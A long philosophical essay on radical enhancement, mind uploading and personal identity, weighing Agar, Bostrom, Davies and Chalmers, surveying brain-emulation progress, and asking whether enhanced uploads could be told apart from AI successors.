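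Agar judges enhancements by two standards. His "objective ideal" measures how much a capacity improves, and his "anthropocentric ideal" measures what using the capacity is worth to human beings, which can fall as performance rises. He adds that people cannot accurately imagine what it is like to engage in superhuman activities, and so are right to take little interest in them. IEET's *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* points out that this part of the argument covers only internal goods, those found in doing the activity itself. If a radically enhanced researcher cured cancer, everyone could value the cure.

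The appeal to species adds little. Agar defines species by interbreeding, and Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, notes that people who lived for centuries might still be able to have children with other humans. If long life made them fearful or cut them off from those they love, that would be just as bad for them if they were still members of *Homo sapiens*. Blackford also doubts that humans share enough values to settle the matter. If they do, impatience with human limits may be one of those values, and a person can value many human things without wanting to stay human.

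Agar also has to get from what *may* happen to what people should do. For this he uses the precautionary principle, which roughly holds that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough to hold back. *The Species-Relativist Argument* objects that the principle is incomplete until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be and what precaution to take. Holding back also has risks, especially for humans who share a world with much more capable AIs. Agar allows for such risks, and would favor having posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid an apocalypse.

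### Bostrom's case for posthuman capacities

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* first circulated in 2006, before Agar's books on radical enhancement, but it answers several of the objections in them. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good. He sets aside costs, risks and effects on society, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people should become posthuman.

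Bostrom's evidence comes largely from what people already want. In one survey, only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or longer. But 64 percent said yes when asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol and tobacco. Bostrom suspects the more practical question came closer to people's real preferences. In another study, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and about 41 percent would not give up any time. On mental abilities, he has only anecdotes and his own observation that gifted people seem at least as eager as others to improve further. He argues that if improvement is still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be odd for its value to end exactly there.

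That is a good argument against a sudden drop in value at the human maximum, but it shows less about what lies far beyond, since patients who want another year of life have not considered whether they want a thousand. Bostrom compares present humans to a tribe in a narrow valley who learn that there is a vast land beyond the ridge. He says that so large a territory probably contains something of enormous value. It probably contains dangers too, and he accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, makes a stronger objection. He argues that Bostrom's case needs universal values that nobody has managed to supply, and that without them posthumanity is an unintelligible concept with no moral force. This seems too strong for health, at least, because anyone who wants to be well at 90 can understand wanting to be well at 150.

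Bostrom doubts that posthumans would lose much of what people now enjoy. Someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and people who find the old challenges too easy can take up harder ones. He also considers the objection that becoming posthuman could not be good for a human, just as becoming a rhododendron could not be good for a clover. He replies that people differ from plants because their interests depend partly on what they care about. Many interests also last only as long as the condition behind them, so a human's need for sleep is no reason to avoid becoming a being that doesn't need it. Commitments to other people can be a stronger reason to stay human. Bostrom's Mr. Bloggs is devoted to a wife who badly wants him to stay human, so the change might be bad for him overall. Bostrom thinks few people have a commitment that becoming posthuman would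 make impossible to keep.

Bostrom mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults lose interest in much that mattered to them as children, and nobody thinks they should have stayed children. Agar replies that most children want to grow up, and that this gives their adult selves some authority over the choices they make as children. An adult who does not expect radical enhancement can reject the authority of a posthuman judge who would dismiss her love for her husband or for Jane Austen's novels. This is a fair defense of people who want to stay human, but it is not an argument against Ruth, because by Agar's account people who expect to enhance themselves radically are in the children's position, and their later selves are the better judges.

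### Davies on the conservative bias

Davies thinks Agar's worry is sound but has nothing essentially to do with species, because what counts is how important a value is to the person who holds it. A young radical may dread turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would still be entirely human, but what she cares about now gives her reason to prevent the change. Conversely, someone whose emotions only torment her might lose little by becoming a pod person.

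He connects this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defense of a "conservative bias". Cohen held that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. A sculptor, for example, has some reason not to destroy a beautiful statue to make a finer one. Davies finds the idea most convincing for close relationships, since nobody who understands friendship would drop a friend for a wittier one. Agar predicts that a person who radically enhanced her thinking would outgrow an unenhanced partner, and that if both partners did it their interests would diverge. Davies is less pessimistic. Someone who tires of Bach may still love music, and a couple with very different minds can still share food, travel and conversation. But enhancement might also make a person see her marriage as meaningless, which gives anyone who cares about her marriage a reason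 not to enhance. Other benefits can outweigh that reason, and they will often be large, because only very powerful enhancements carry this risk.

Davies does not extend the argument to longer life. Agar fears that people with centuries to lose would become too cautious even for a trip to the cinema. If so, they would still love the people they were avoiding, and would have a motive to overcome their fear. In Davies's example, a woman who learns that hunting tigers is illegal may still wish she could do it, but if she comes to see it as cruel, she no longer wants to. Radical cognitive enhancement might remove people's attachments as seeing the cruelty removes her wish to hunt, while a longer life would leave them in place. The conservative bias gives Ruth little reason to reject uploading as such, provided that the upload keeps her attachments, but much more reason to reject replacing her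 ways of feeling.

Brennan proposes to reach radical enhancement gradually, through moderate steps spread over many generations. No one would change more than moderately from her own starting point, set no earlier than age two. Parents would have to provide some of the accumulated enhancements before birth or in early childhood. Each generation could stop the process. Such gradual change may seem harmless, but it avoids upheaval in adult lives only by relying on parents to choose for their children, where the appeal to freedom is weakest.

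A slow change can still end in a loss worth preventing. Davies describes a young couple in love who go into politics and drift into a marriage of convenience that neither regrets. If they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reason to resist it. Agar makes a similar point about dementia, which people want to prevent however gradually it develops. The couple is the better example because enhancement is supposed to add abilities, not destroy them as dementia does.

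Blackford gives another reason for caution. People who become parents or doctors also change their values, but they can first observe other parents and doctors. The first radically enhanced people would have no such examples. Blackford therefore wants societies to go through moderate enhancement first and assess the results along the way. This reason grows weaker as more people undergo radical enhancement, because others can then observe how it changed them.

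These arguments concern whether radical enhancement would be wise. People are free to make unwise choices, such as marrying badly or wasting their talents, so a claim based on freedom would still include radical enhancement even if Agar were right about everyone. A claim based on welfare is more vulnerable, because a person's own good cannot entitle her to something that would make her worse off. If Davies is right, whether radical enhancement would make someone worse off varies from person to person.

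### Unlimited culture with fixed abilities

If human culture and knowledge could develop without limit while people kept roughly their present abilities, humanity would still have a great deal of room to develop. By Blackford's figures, *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 to 300,000 years, and in that time people invented writing, science and democracy without redesigning their brains.

The greatest loss of welfare would be in health, since treatments that kept people vigorous far beyond the present maximum would count as radical enhancement. The conservative bias gives little reason to refuse such treatments. If the arrangement made an exception for healthspan, it might meet most of a welfare claim. How much it would leave unmet depends on whether Bostrom is right about how much better posthuman life could be.

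Whether people lose freedom when their abilities stay fixed depends on the reason. Nobody loses any if nobody wants to change, but if the AIs forbid change, they override the choices of everyone who wants it, however rich the surrounding culture, and they would have to justify the limit.

Achievement is the hardest to reconcile with fixed abilities. Danaher notes in *Enhancement* that people can handle only a few variables in mind at once. Teams, notation and computers get around this limit for many purposes, but someone who relies on them may get answers she doesn't understand. According to Brennan, Agar worries that radically enhanced scientists would produce theories that their unenhanced colleagues could not follow, and counts this against enhancement. AIs could produce such theories even if no human were enhanced, and the same worry would then count in favor of enhancing people enough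 to keep up. Danaher argues similarly in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that people may need biomedical enhancement to protect their present values against technologies outside the body.

Activities whose value lies in doing them would survive better. Chess is still worth playing even though computers win, and a novelist needs no superhuman powers to write about human life. But if the achievement that matters is discovering what nobody knew before, people with fixed abilities might eventually be unable to contribute. How much enhancement they needed would then depend on how far ahead the AIs were, and if the AIs kept improving, moderate enhancement would not be enough for long.

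## Whether enhanced uploads could be told apart from AI successors

People with fixed abilities would fall further behind as AIs improved, and some would probably respond as Ruth did. Her story assumes that nobody examining her today could find a difference between her and the AI she works beside. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument both depend on what "alike" means, because step 3 requires enhancement to make some people and AIs alike, and step 4 requires beings who are alike today to have the same standing.

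### Four kinds of likeness

Two minds can be alike in behavior and ability, in internal organization, in conscious experience, or in history.

Two systems can easily behave alike but be organized differently inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to run brains on computers, therefore distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system by any means, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the original's internal causes and effects, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that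 it was missing.

That test would expose an impostor in Ruth's first year as an upload. Four centuries later it would be useless, because Ruth would have lost her childhood memories too, and both she and the AI would look up the answer in the archive.

Two minds with the same organization might still differ in experience, since it isn't obvious that they must feel the same, or feel anything. Minds that are alike in all these respects can also have different histories. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin has the same organization and, he thinks, the same experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Step 3 requires similar behavior, organization and experience, but allows different histories.

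### How much of the original brain would remain

The biological core that Chalmers expects people to give up is slow compared with a computer. Neurons fire up to a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times a second. A person with a living brain and excellent implants would still have to wait whenever a thought passed through neurons.

Moving to a computer does not by itself make the organization of a mind less human. If Ruth's upload ran a thousand times faster than her brain did, the same pattern of causes and effects would unfold more quickly. But she could still keep only a few things in mind at once, and to match the AI's capacity she would have to change how her mind is organized.

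The rate of change then mostly determines how much of the old design survives. Suppose that each year Ruth replaces 1 percent of her mind's working parts, chosen at random from those she has at the time. After 400 years, about 2 percent of her original organization is left. If she replaces 0.1 percent a year, about two thirds is left. Real people would not choose at random. Davies's argument about the conservative bias gives them reason to keep the parts that support their attachments, so a person could completely rebuild her ability to do arithmetic without changing her affection for her daughter.

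Hardware, however, would give uploads a reason to become more like AI. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the survey's project lead, explains that brain models suit present computers badly because the chips spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating. An upload that paid for its own computing would save a good deal of money by reorganizing itself to suit the hardware, as AI would already do. Engineers might also make AI more like uploads, since some people study brain emulation in the hope of building AI with an architecture that resembles ours.

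None of this makes convergence inevitable. Schons compares language models to airplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Two minds could likewise match each other in every task while working quite differently inside. So step 3 is plausible for behavior and ability, but internal organization could converge if people redesigned themselves without much regard for what they had been.

A defender of the line could therefore insist that most posthumans would keep some trace of their human origins, but such a trace is a weak reason to give them a different standing from AIs. A schoolteacher's habit of explaining everything twice would hardly entitle Ruth to anything, and engineers could give the AI the same habit.

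### What brain emulation can do so far

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's whole brain. An emulation needs a connectome (a wiring diagram of the neurons), recordings of what the neurons do in a living animal, and a computer model that fits both. The table shows the state of this work in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed.

| Species | Neurons | Most recorded at once, neuron by neuron | Wiring diagram |
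|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half | complete, from about ten worms |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80 percent of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal | whole brain imaged, checking under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | part of the brain | complete for both sexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million, or a little over 1 percent | one cubic millimeter |
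| Human | about 86 billion | tiny samples from patients | about one cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked |

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the largest brain map to date, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

Brain wiring diagrams are quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. By Schons's figures, mapping a whole brain for about a billion dollars would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. Checking a mouse neuron by hand currently costs about $1,000, but software is taking over that work.

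Recording activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimeter or so of a mouse's brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would record every neuron in a mouse at once. For anything larger than a fish larva or an insect, researchers will have to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, then predict what a larger brain's neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry.

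Ruth's brain could be sliced and mapped in full after her death, but the map would not directly show how strongly each connection worked or how each cell responded. A model trained on other brains would have to estimate those values, so from the start, part of her upload would be based on people in general.

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years. A first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He admits the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. His human estimates are for a generic brain assembled from many people's data. Copying a particular person, with her memories and character, would be a further, more speculative step. The Allen Institute, which has mapped part of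 the mouse brain, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away.

The dates could also be too late. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years, and that human checking alone would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. Because estimates can fall this far in three years, those for the 2040s deserve little weight.

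### What the simulated flies show

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fly. It released a video of a virtual fly finding food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system in more modest terms. Its brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's wiring diagram. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual body to the brain model and back. The model uses a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, and these control direction and speed. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a walking fly, move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The model barely learns and has almost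 no hunger or hormones. The company calls its vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

Two weeks later, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded with what they called a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body and successfully trained the combination to walk. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that a randomly wired network might do as well. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

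The release of the male fly map in September prompted many amateur demonstrations, including a fly brain that played the video game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how they worked. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and could not play others. In several other demonstrations, programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, which made the wiring irrelevant. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact wiring diagram to run the whole loop from sensing to moving is still a research problem.

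The wiring does contain information. In a 2024 study led by Shiu, researchers gave every model neuron identical properties and set the strength of all the connections with a single number found by trial and error. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly. But the sphinx shows that convincing movement is poor evidence of what produces it. If a worm's wiring can produce a fly's walk, an examiner cannot tell from behavior alone whether Ruth's mind still works like the schoolteacher's, or ever did.

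### AI arrives first

Highly capable AI is already arriving, while human uploading is decades away by the estimates above. Anyone who eventually uploads will therefore enter a world that AIs have already changed and perhaps run.

They may need the AIs' help. AI software already traces and checks neurons, and more capable AI might be able to predict a brain's activity from its structure. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process as much as it shortens the parts done on a computer, because people or robots still have to fix, slice, stain and image tissue, and the chemical steps are slow.

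They may also need permission, or at least a lot of hardware. Schons estimates that emulating one human would take about 20,000 of today's graphics chips, even with very simple model neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion crude neurons on 14,000 chips, partly guessing the wiring from an MRI scan. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. Whoever controlled the large data centers would therefore decide who could upload.

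Relying on AIs to make uploads could also affect the result. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Hormones, support cells and particular proteins might all matter, or very few of them might. If AIs did the work, they would decide which details to keep, and the customer's family could judge the upload mainly by its behavior.

A human who uploaded in 2050 would also be a beginner among minds that had been improving for decades. The upload would have a strong incentive to redesign itself quickly, and quick redesign preserves the least of a mind's original organization.

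### Whether an upload would be conscious

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could have experiences. Chalmers describes biological theorists, who hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no upload could have it. He contrasts them with functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on causal organization, so a computer organized in the right way would be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He points out that nobody can explain how neurons produce experience or how silicon would, and that no known difference between them favors neurons.

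His main argument uses gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she talks and acts just as she would have without the surgery. If she said at the start that she was conscious, she will say so at the end. By then, her experience must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

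If her experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron took her from full experience to none. But the surgeons could have replaced that neuron in ten smaller stages. Then either her experience faded over those stages, or replacing a tiny part of the neuron ended it. The second possibility becomes harder to believe as the stages get smaller.

If her experience faded, at some point she still had some, but much less than before. Perhaps she saw only in black and white while praising the red of the tulips and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. She would be badly wrong about her own experience even though her reasoning worked perfectly. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that her experience most likely lasted throughout.

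People can be wrong in this way. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can still see. But their judgment is impaired as well as their sight, and by hypothesis Ruth's judgment is intact. The fading case is strange enough to count against the biological view, though it isn't a contradiction.

Chalmers believes a related argument shows that the *kind* of experience would also stay the same. He calls consciousness an organizational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same causal organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A simulated computer is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on more than causal organization. Someone who thinks consciousness is like wetness will reject Chalmers's conclusion, but then has to explain what happened to Ruth during the surgery.

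The argument covers only part of Ruth's life. It assumes that a computer can calculate everything a neuron does and that each replacement is perfect. A real upload that left out hormones, for example, would not be an exact functional copy. The argument also stops applying when she starts to enhance herself, because an improved part does not do what the old part did. It never applied to the AI, which did not begin as anyone's brain. If Chalmers is right, the AI could be conscious without living tissue, but whether it is depends on which kinds of organization produce experience, which nobody knows.

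### Biological and idealist objections

A biological theorist can accept that Ruth's behavior would stay the same but deny that this is evidence about her experience. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further and question the assumption that matter comes first and gives rise to mind. In their view, which they call biological idealism, experience is fundamental, and a living body that feeds, repairs itself and resists decay is how an individual subject of experience appears in the physical world. Something that does not maintain itself in this way is not a subject, however well it imitates one.

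They compare ordinary experiences, such as seeing red, to waves on a pool. The pool is the continuous process of being alive, which goes on in dreamless sleep and in a newborn baby. They think an AI might imitate every wave, but without the pool there would be nobody there. To illustrate the moral consequence, they imagine an AI and an incubator that need the same power socket. The AI begs not to be switched off, while the premature baby in the incubator cannot say anything. They would unplug the AI, and think this would do it no harm.

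Almost anyone would save the baby, including people who think the AI might be conscious, so the example does little to support the theory. Bekkers and Ciaunica also accept that observation alone cannot decide between their metaphysics and its rivals, and they prefer theirs because they find it simpler and more coherent. They argue that if a machine had experiences without being alive, this would be so unlike our own case that it would need a different word. But if a machine could suffer, the suffering would matter whatever we called it.

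Gradual replacement also poses a problem for them. Halfway through, Ruth still has a living body and half a living brain. If being alive is what makes her a subject, she presumably remains one, but it is unclear whether she would stop being one when her last neuron was gone or only when her body was gone too.

Even if the biological view is correct, it doesn't separate Ruth from the AI, because neither is alive in the relevant sense and so neither is conscious. It would separate both of them from people who kept their living brains. If Chalmers is right about speed, those people cannot keep up.

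### How a difference in consciousness could stay hidden

Two minds that behave identically could still differ in consciousness if they are organized differently. Suppose experience requires a particular arrangement, such as a certain kind of feedback between parts of the system. Ruth might have kept that arrangement while the AI's engineers never built it. Or she might have removed it in her third century because it was slow, without knowing what it did.

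Both would go on talking about their inner lives. The AI would do so because it learned to talk from people who had them, just as the diary model would describe a childhood it never had. Ruth would do so out of habits of speech she formed when the descriptions were true. Asking them would therefore not show whether either was conscious, and, as Chalmers notes, we have no "consciousness meter". An examiner would find that they were built differently but could not tell whether the difference mattered.

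Ruth's history is some evidence that she is still conscious. She was conscious as a schoolteacher, and each change she made started from a mind that probably still was. The AI didn't start from a conscious person. The evidence gets weaker with every major redesign, but it could justify more confidence that Ruth is conscious than that the AI is.

If Ruth and the AI have identical organization, as step 3 requires, this evidence no longer favors Ruth over the AI. On the functionalist view, whatever makes Ruth conscious also makes the AI conscious, and on the biological view neither is conscious. A possible hidden difference in consciousness is therefore a reason to doubt that enhanced uploads and AIs would be fully alike, and it matters in practice, but anyone who grants that they would be fully alike can't use it to tell them apart.

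### Whether standing can depend on history

They would then differ only in their history, so step 4 depends on whether a difference in history can justify a difference in what others owe them. Three cases suggest that it sometimes can.

If a forger copied a Vermeer so exactly that no laboratory could tell the two apart, most people would still rather own the original because Vermeer painted it, even if nobody had tried to deceive them. So things that are identical now can differ in value because of their past. But paintings have no interests, and nobody owes the original anything for its own sake. The example therefore shows only that history can matter to *us*, and step 4's critics need to show more than that.

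Suppose that a woman has a daughter and that, by coincidence, an unrelated stranger is exactly like the daughter, down to false memories of growing up in the same house. If both girls were drowning, the mother would have a reason to prefer her daughter, even though a passerby would have no reason to prefer either. She also owes her daughter years of care that she doesn't owe the double. If the girls were mixed up in a hospital and nobody could tell them apart, her duty would still be to her daughter, though she wouldn't know which girl that was.

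A debt is a less sentimental example. If one of two identical people lent you a thousand dollars last spring, and both now remember doing it, you owe the money to the one who lent it. Paying the other one by mistake would not settle the debt, and nobody would conclude from this that the lender is the more valuable person.

Chalmers describes a similar situation with uploads. Dave's brain is copied without damage, so a biological Dave and a digital Dave wake up with the same memories. Chalmers writes that it seems natural for the digital Dave to have some rights, but for the biological Dave to keep Dave's possessions and friends. He uses the case to ask which of them is Dave, but it also shows how readily we give different claims to two very similar minds. One could object that the digital Dave has as good a claim to the friendships as anyone, and the friends might agree. Even so, the dispute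 between the two would be about what had happened to them, since their minds on waking would not give either a stronger claim.

These cases work because they concern special claims, which particular people owe to others because of something that has passed between them. Step 4 is false for special claims, but it is convincing about basic moral status, which is what anyone owes a being because of what it is, such as not to torture it or kill it for convenience. If Ruth and the AI are alike in abilities, organization and experience, it would be arbitrary to count her pain for more because she was once a schoolteacher. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such distinctions to caste.

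We can also use this distinction to tell when an appeal to history turns into caste. The lender's history explains only why she is owed a thousand dollars, whereas a caste system uses ancestry to rank people in everything. If Ruth and the AI shared Bekkers and Ciaunica's power socket and only one could stay on, her human past would not by itself give her priority, though a contract that promised her the electricity might.

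This reply depends on humanity having a special claim to develop, and the usual grounds for the claim don't obviously make it special. If people may develop because they would live better lives, or because they are entitled to shape their own lives, the same reasons apply to any AI with similar interests. Achievement is a more promising ground, because someone can have a reason to finish a project that her own people began. There may be other grounds. Humans wrote what the AIs learned from and built the first machines they ran on, so one could argue that the AIs are indebted to them. But humans can be indebted to AIs too, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people would owe special duties to the AIs they created.

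Even if AIs have as good a claim to develop as humans do, the two claims are separate, and a future that satisfied the AIs' claim could leave humanity's unmet. Similarly, two hungry people have equal claims to food for the same reason, but feeding one leaves the other hungry.

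## Whether a person survives being uploaded

If uploads are conscious, as functionalists expect, Ruth's upload will remember her life and feel certain of having lived it. That certainty doesn't show that Ruth survived, because Chalmers's imaginary twin would feel just as certain of being Chalmers and would be mistaken. Either Ruth woke up in the computer, or she died at seventy and the upload is a very good copy of her.

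Whether a person survives being uploaded is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two new coins can be exactly alike and still be two coins. A soldier who comes home "a different person" is still numerically the same person who left, because someone has to continue existing in order to change.

An upload cannot tell by introspection whether it is the original person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and builds a perfect duplicate in an identical box. Two people wake up with the same memories and the same reasons for thinking they are the original, and one of them is wrong. An upload's enthusiasm for uploading is no better as evidence that the person survived. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about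 preserving people for later revival, noted that a faithful emulation of someone keen on uploading would by definition still be keen on it.

### Theories of survival

Chalmers describes three main kinds of theory about what keeps a person in existence.

- On biological theories, a person survives only if her brain or her living organism does.
- On psychological theories, she survives if some later being is psychologically continuous with her, so that its memories, beliefs and character come from hers in the right way.
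- On closest-continuer theories, she survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, subject to certain conditions.

Psychological theorists disagree about what "the right way" is. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a narrow view from a wide one. On the narrow view, the psychological links must run through a continuously existing piece of mental hardware, normally the brain. On the wide view, any causal route is enough, including a scan stored on a disk. The table shows what each theory implies about Ruth's survival, assuming the procedure works perfectly.

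| Theory | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | Nondestructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | She dies | She dies if her brain has to stay biological; otherwise she lives as long as her body does | She stays in her body, and the upload is someone new |
| Narrow psychological | She dies | She survives | She stays in her body, and the upload is someone new |
| Wide psychological | She survives | She survives | Two later beings are both continuous with her |
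| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives | She stays in her body, and the upload is someone new |

On the biological view, whether a person survives gradual uploading depends on what happens to her body, because an organism can outlive its original brain. If surgeons replace Ruth's neurons with silicon ones inside her skull and her heart keeps beating, the organism survives. If they then move everything to a data center and bury the body, she dies at that point.

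According to Chalmers, 34 percent of the 931 professional philosophers surveyed in 2009 accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17 percent a biological view, and 12 percent a "further-fact" view, on which survival is something beyond the physical and psychological facts. The survey covered teletransportation, though not uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Overall, 38 percent called this survival and 31 percent called it death. Those with a psychological view favored survival by 67 percent to 22, and those with a biological view favored death by 70 percent to 12.

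An upload would also lack Ruth's body. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether an emulation would need to simulate the original body, down to its biochemistry, to preserve her identity and memories. The argument for accepting an adequate substitute is that people who lose limbs or organs, or have artificial cochleas or retinas, remain themselves. This suggests that a person's identity isn't closely tied to her whole body, but it doesn't show which of the narrow and wide psychological views is right, because all these people kept their brains.

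### The argument from nondestructive uploading

Chalmers bases his argument for pessimism on a case where the scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed. He calls the biological man BioDave and the upload DigiDave.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, then DigiDave is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

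Premise 1 is plausible because BioDave has merely had a brain scan, and it would be odd if that had stopped him from being Dave. Premise 2 is plausible because the clinic makes DigiDave in the same way in both cases, and destroying a brain in the next room doesn't affect the upload.

According to IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci similarly argues that if destructive uploading differs from non-destructive uploading only in destroying the original, then it is suicide, or perhaps murder. IEET's reviewer objects that Chalmers had already made this argument, and that it ignores gradual uploading. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) reports that Pigliucci finds it self-evident that Captain Kirk dies every time he uses the *Star Trek* transporter, and that he accuses believers in uploading of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the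 body. The blogger replies that uploading requires only the kind of dualism that separates software from hardware. That answers the charge of dualism, but it doesn't resolve the case of BioDave, because the same software can run on two machines at once.

Biological theorists and narrow psychological theorists accept the whole argument. Closest-continuer theorists reject premise 2, since DigiDave is Dave's closest continuer only when BioDave is gone. Their view makes survival depend on events outside the upload. Suppose a machine is designed to start Ruth's upload and destroy her brain at the same instant. On this view, the upload is Ruth if the machine destroys her brain but someone else if that part of the machine jams, even though nothing about the upload itself differs.

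Supporters of the wide psychological theory of identity have reason to reject premise 1, that DigiDave is not Dave, because DigiDave is fully psychologically continuous with Dave. But so is BioDave, and Dave cannot be identical to both.

### Fission and what matters in survival

Philosophers call such a case fission, and their standard example is a brain transplant. Some people with severe epilepsy have survived the removal of half their brain, so suppose that either half of Ruth's brain could carry her memories and character. Surgeons transplant each half into a different body with an empty skull, and two people wake up, Lefty and Righty.

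If only the left half had survived the operation, a psychological theorist would say that Ruth had survived as Lefty, and likewise as Righty if only the right half had. But when both halves survive, she cannot be identical to both. If she were, Lefty and Righty would be the same person, but Lefty can die while Righty goes on living. She can't be just one of them either, because nothing favors one over the other.

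Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, compares uploading to the natural splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens to about one in 200. Neither twin is numerically identical to the other or to the embryo they came from, although nothing we would ordinarily call a death has occurred.

The most common solution is a non-branching rule, by which a later person is Ruth only if no one else at that time is continuous with her. The rule avoids the contradiction, but it implies that fission would kill Ruth and that she could survive by having the surgeon discard half of her brain.

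Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, shows that the rule fits nondestructive uploading badly. Under the rule, if Martians secretly scanned your brain tonight and ran the copy, you would cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with your body and your memories would finish it. The rule could be amended so that when a copy and an original both exist, the one with the original body is you, but then the body would matter only when there are two candidates, and Olson can find no principle behind this.

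The philosopher David Lewis offered another solution. He held that there were two people all along, who shared a body and a life until the operation separated them, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This view is logically consistent, but it implies that the number of people who taught in Ruth's classroom depends on what a surgeon did decades later.

Parfit concluded instead that Ruth has reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically connected or continuous with her, and that identity itself doesn't matter. Usually that person is Ruth herself, but two people can stand in this relation to her even though she cannot be identical to both. She therefore has no reason to want one half of her brain destroyed. Most people in her place would rather have both halves survive. If the non-branching rule is right, they prefer an outcome in which they stop existing, and Parfit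 thought this preference was sensible.

This would mean that premise 1 is strictly true and DigiDave is not Dave, but that Dave still gets everything that made survival worth wanting. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to the argument from nondestructive uploading.

Olson tests the claim that uploading preserves what matters by imagining a kidnapping. Criminals will scan his brain without damaging it, start an upload and then torture either the upload or the man with his body, whichever he chooses. If the claim is true, a purely selfish person should be indifferent, but Olson would much rather they tortured the upload. He admits that his reaction may be mistaken.

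Most people would probably share this intuition, and it seems to show a limit to Parfit's argument. If the criminals had Lefty and Righty instead, Ruth would have no selfish reason to prefer that they torture one rather than the other. Each has half of her brain, while an upload has none of it. So Parfit may be right about divided brains even if a scan does not carry over what matters.

### The argument from gradual uploading

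Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits each month. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. Chalmers argues that the result is still Dave.

1. At every stage, Dave after the next replacement is the same person as Dave before it.
2. If that is true at every stage, then the fully uploaded being after 100 months is Dave.
3. So the fully uploaded being is Dave.

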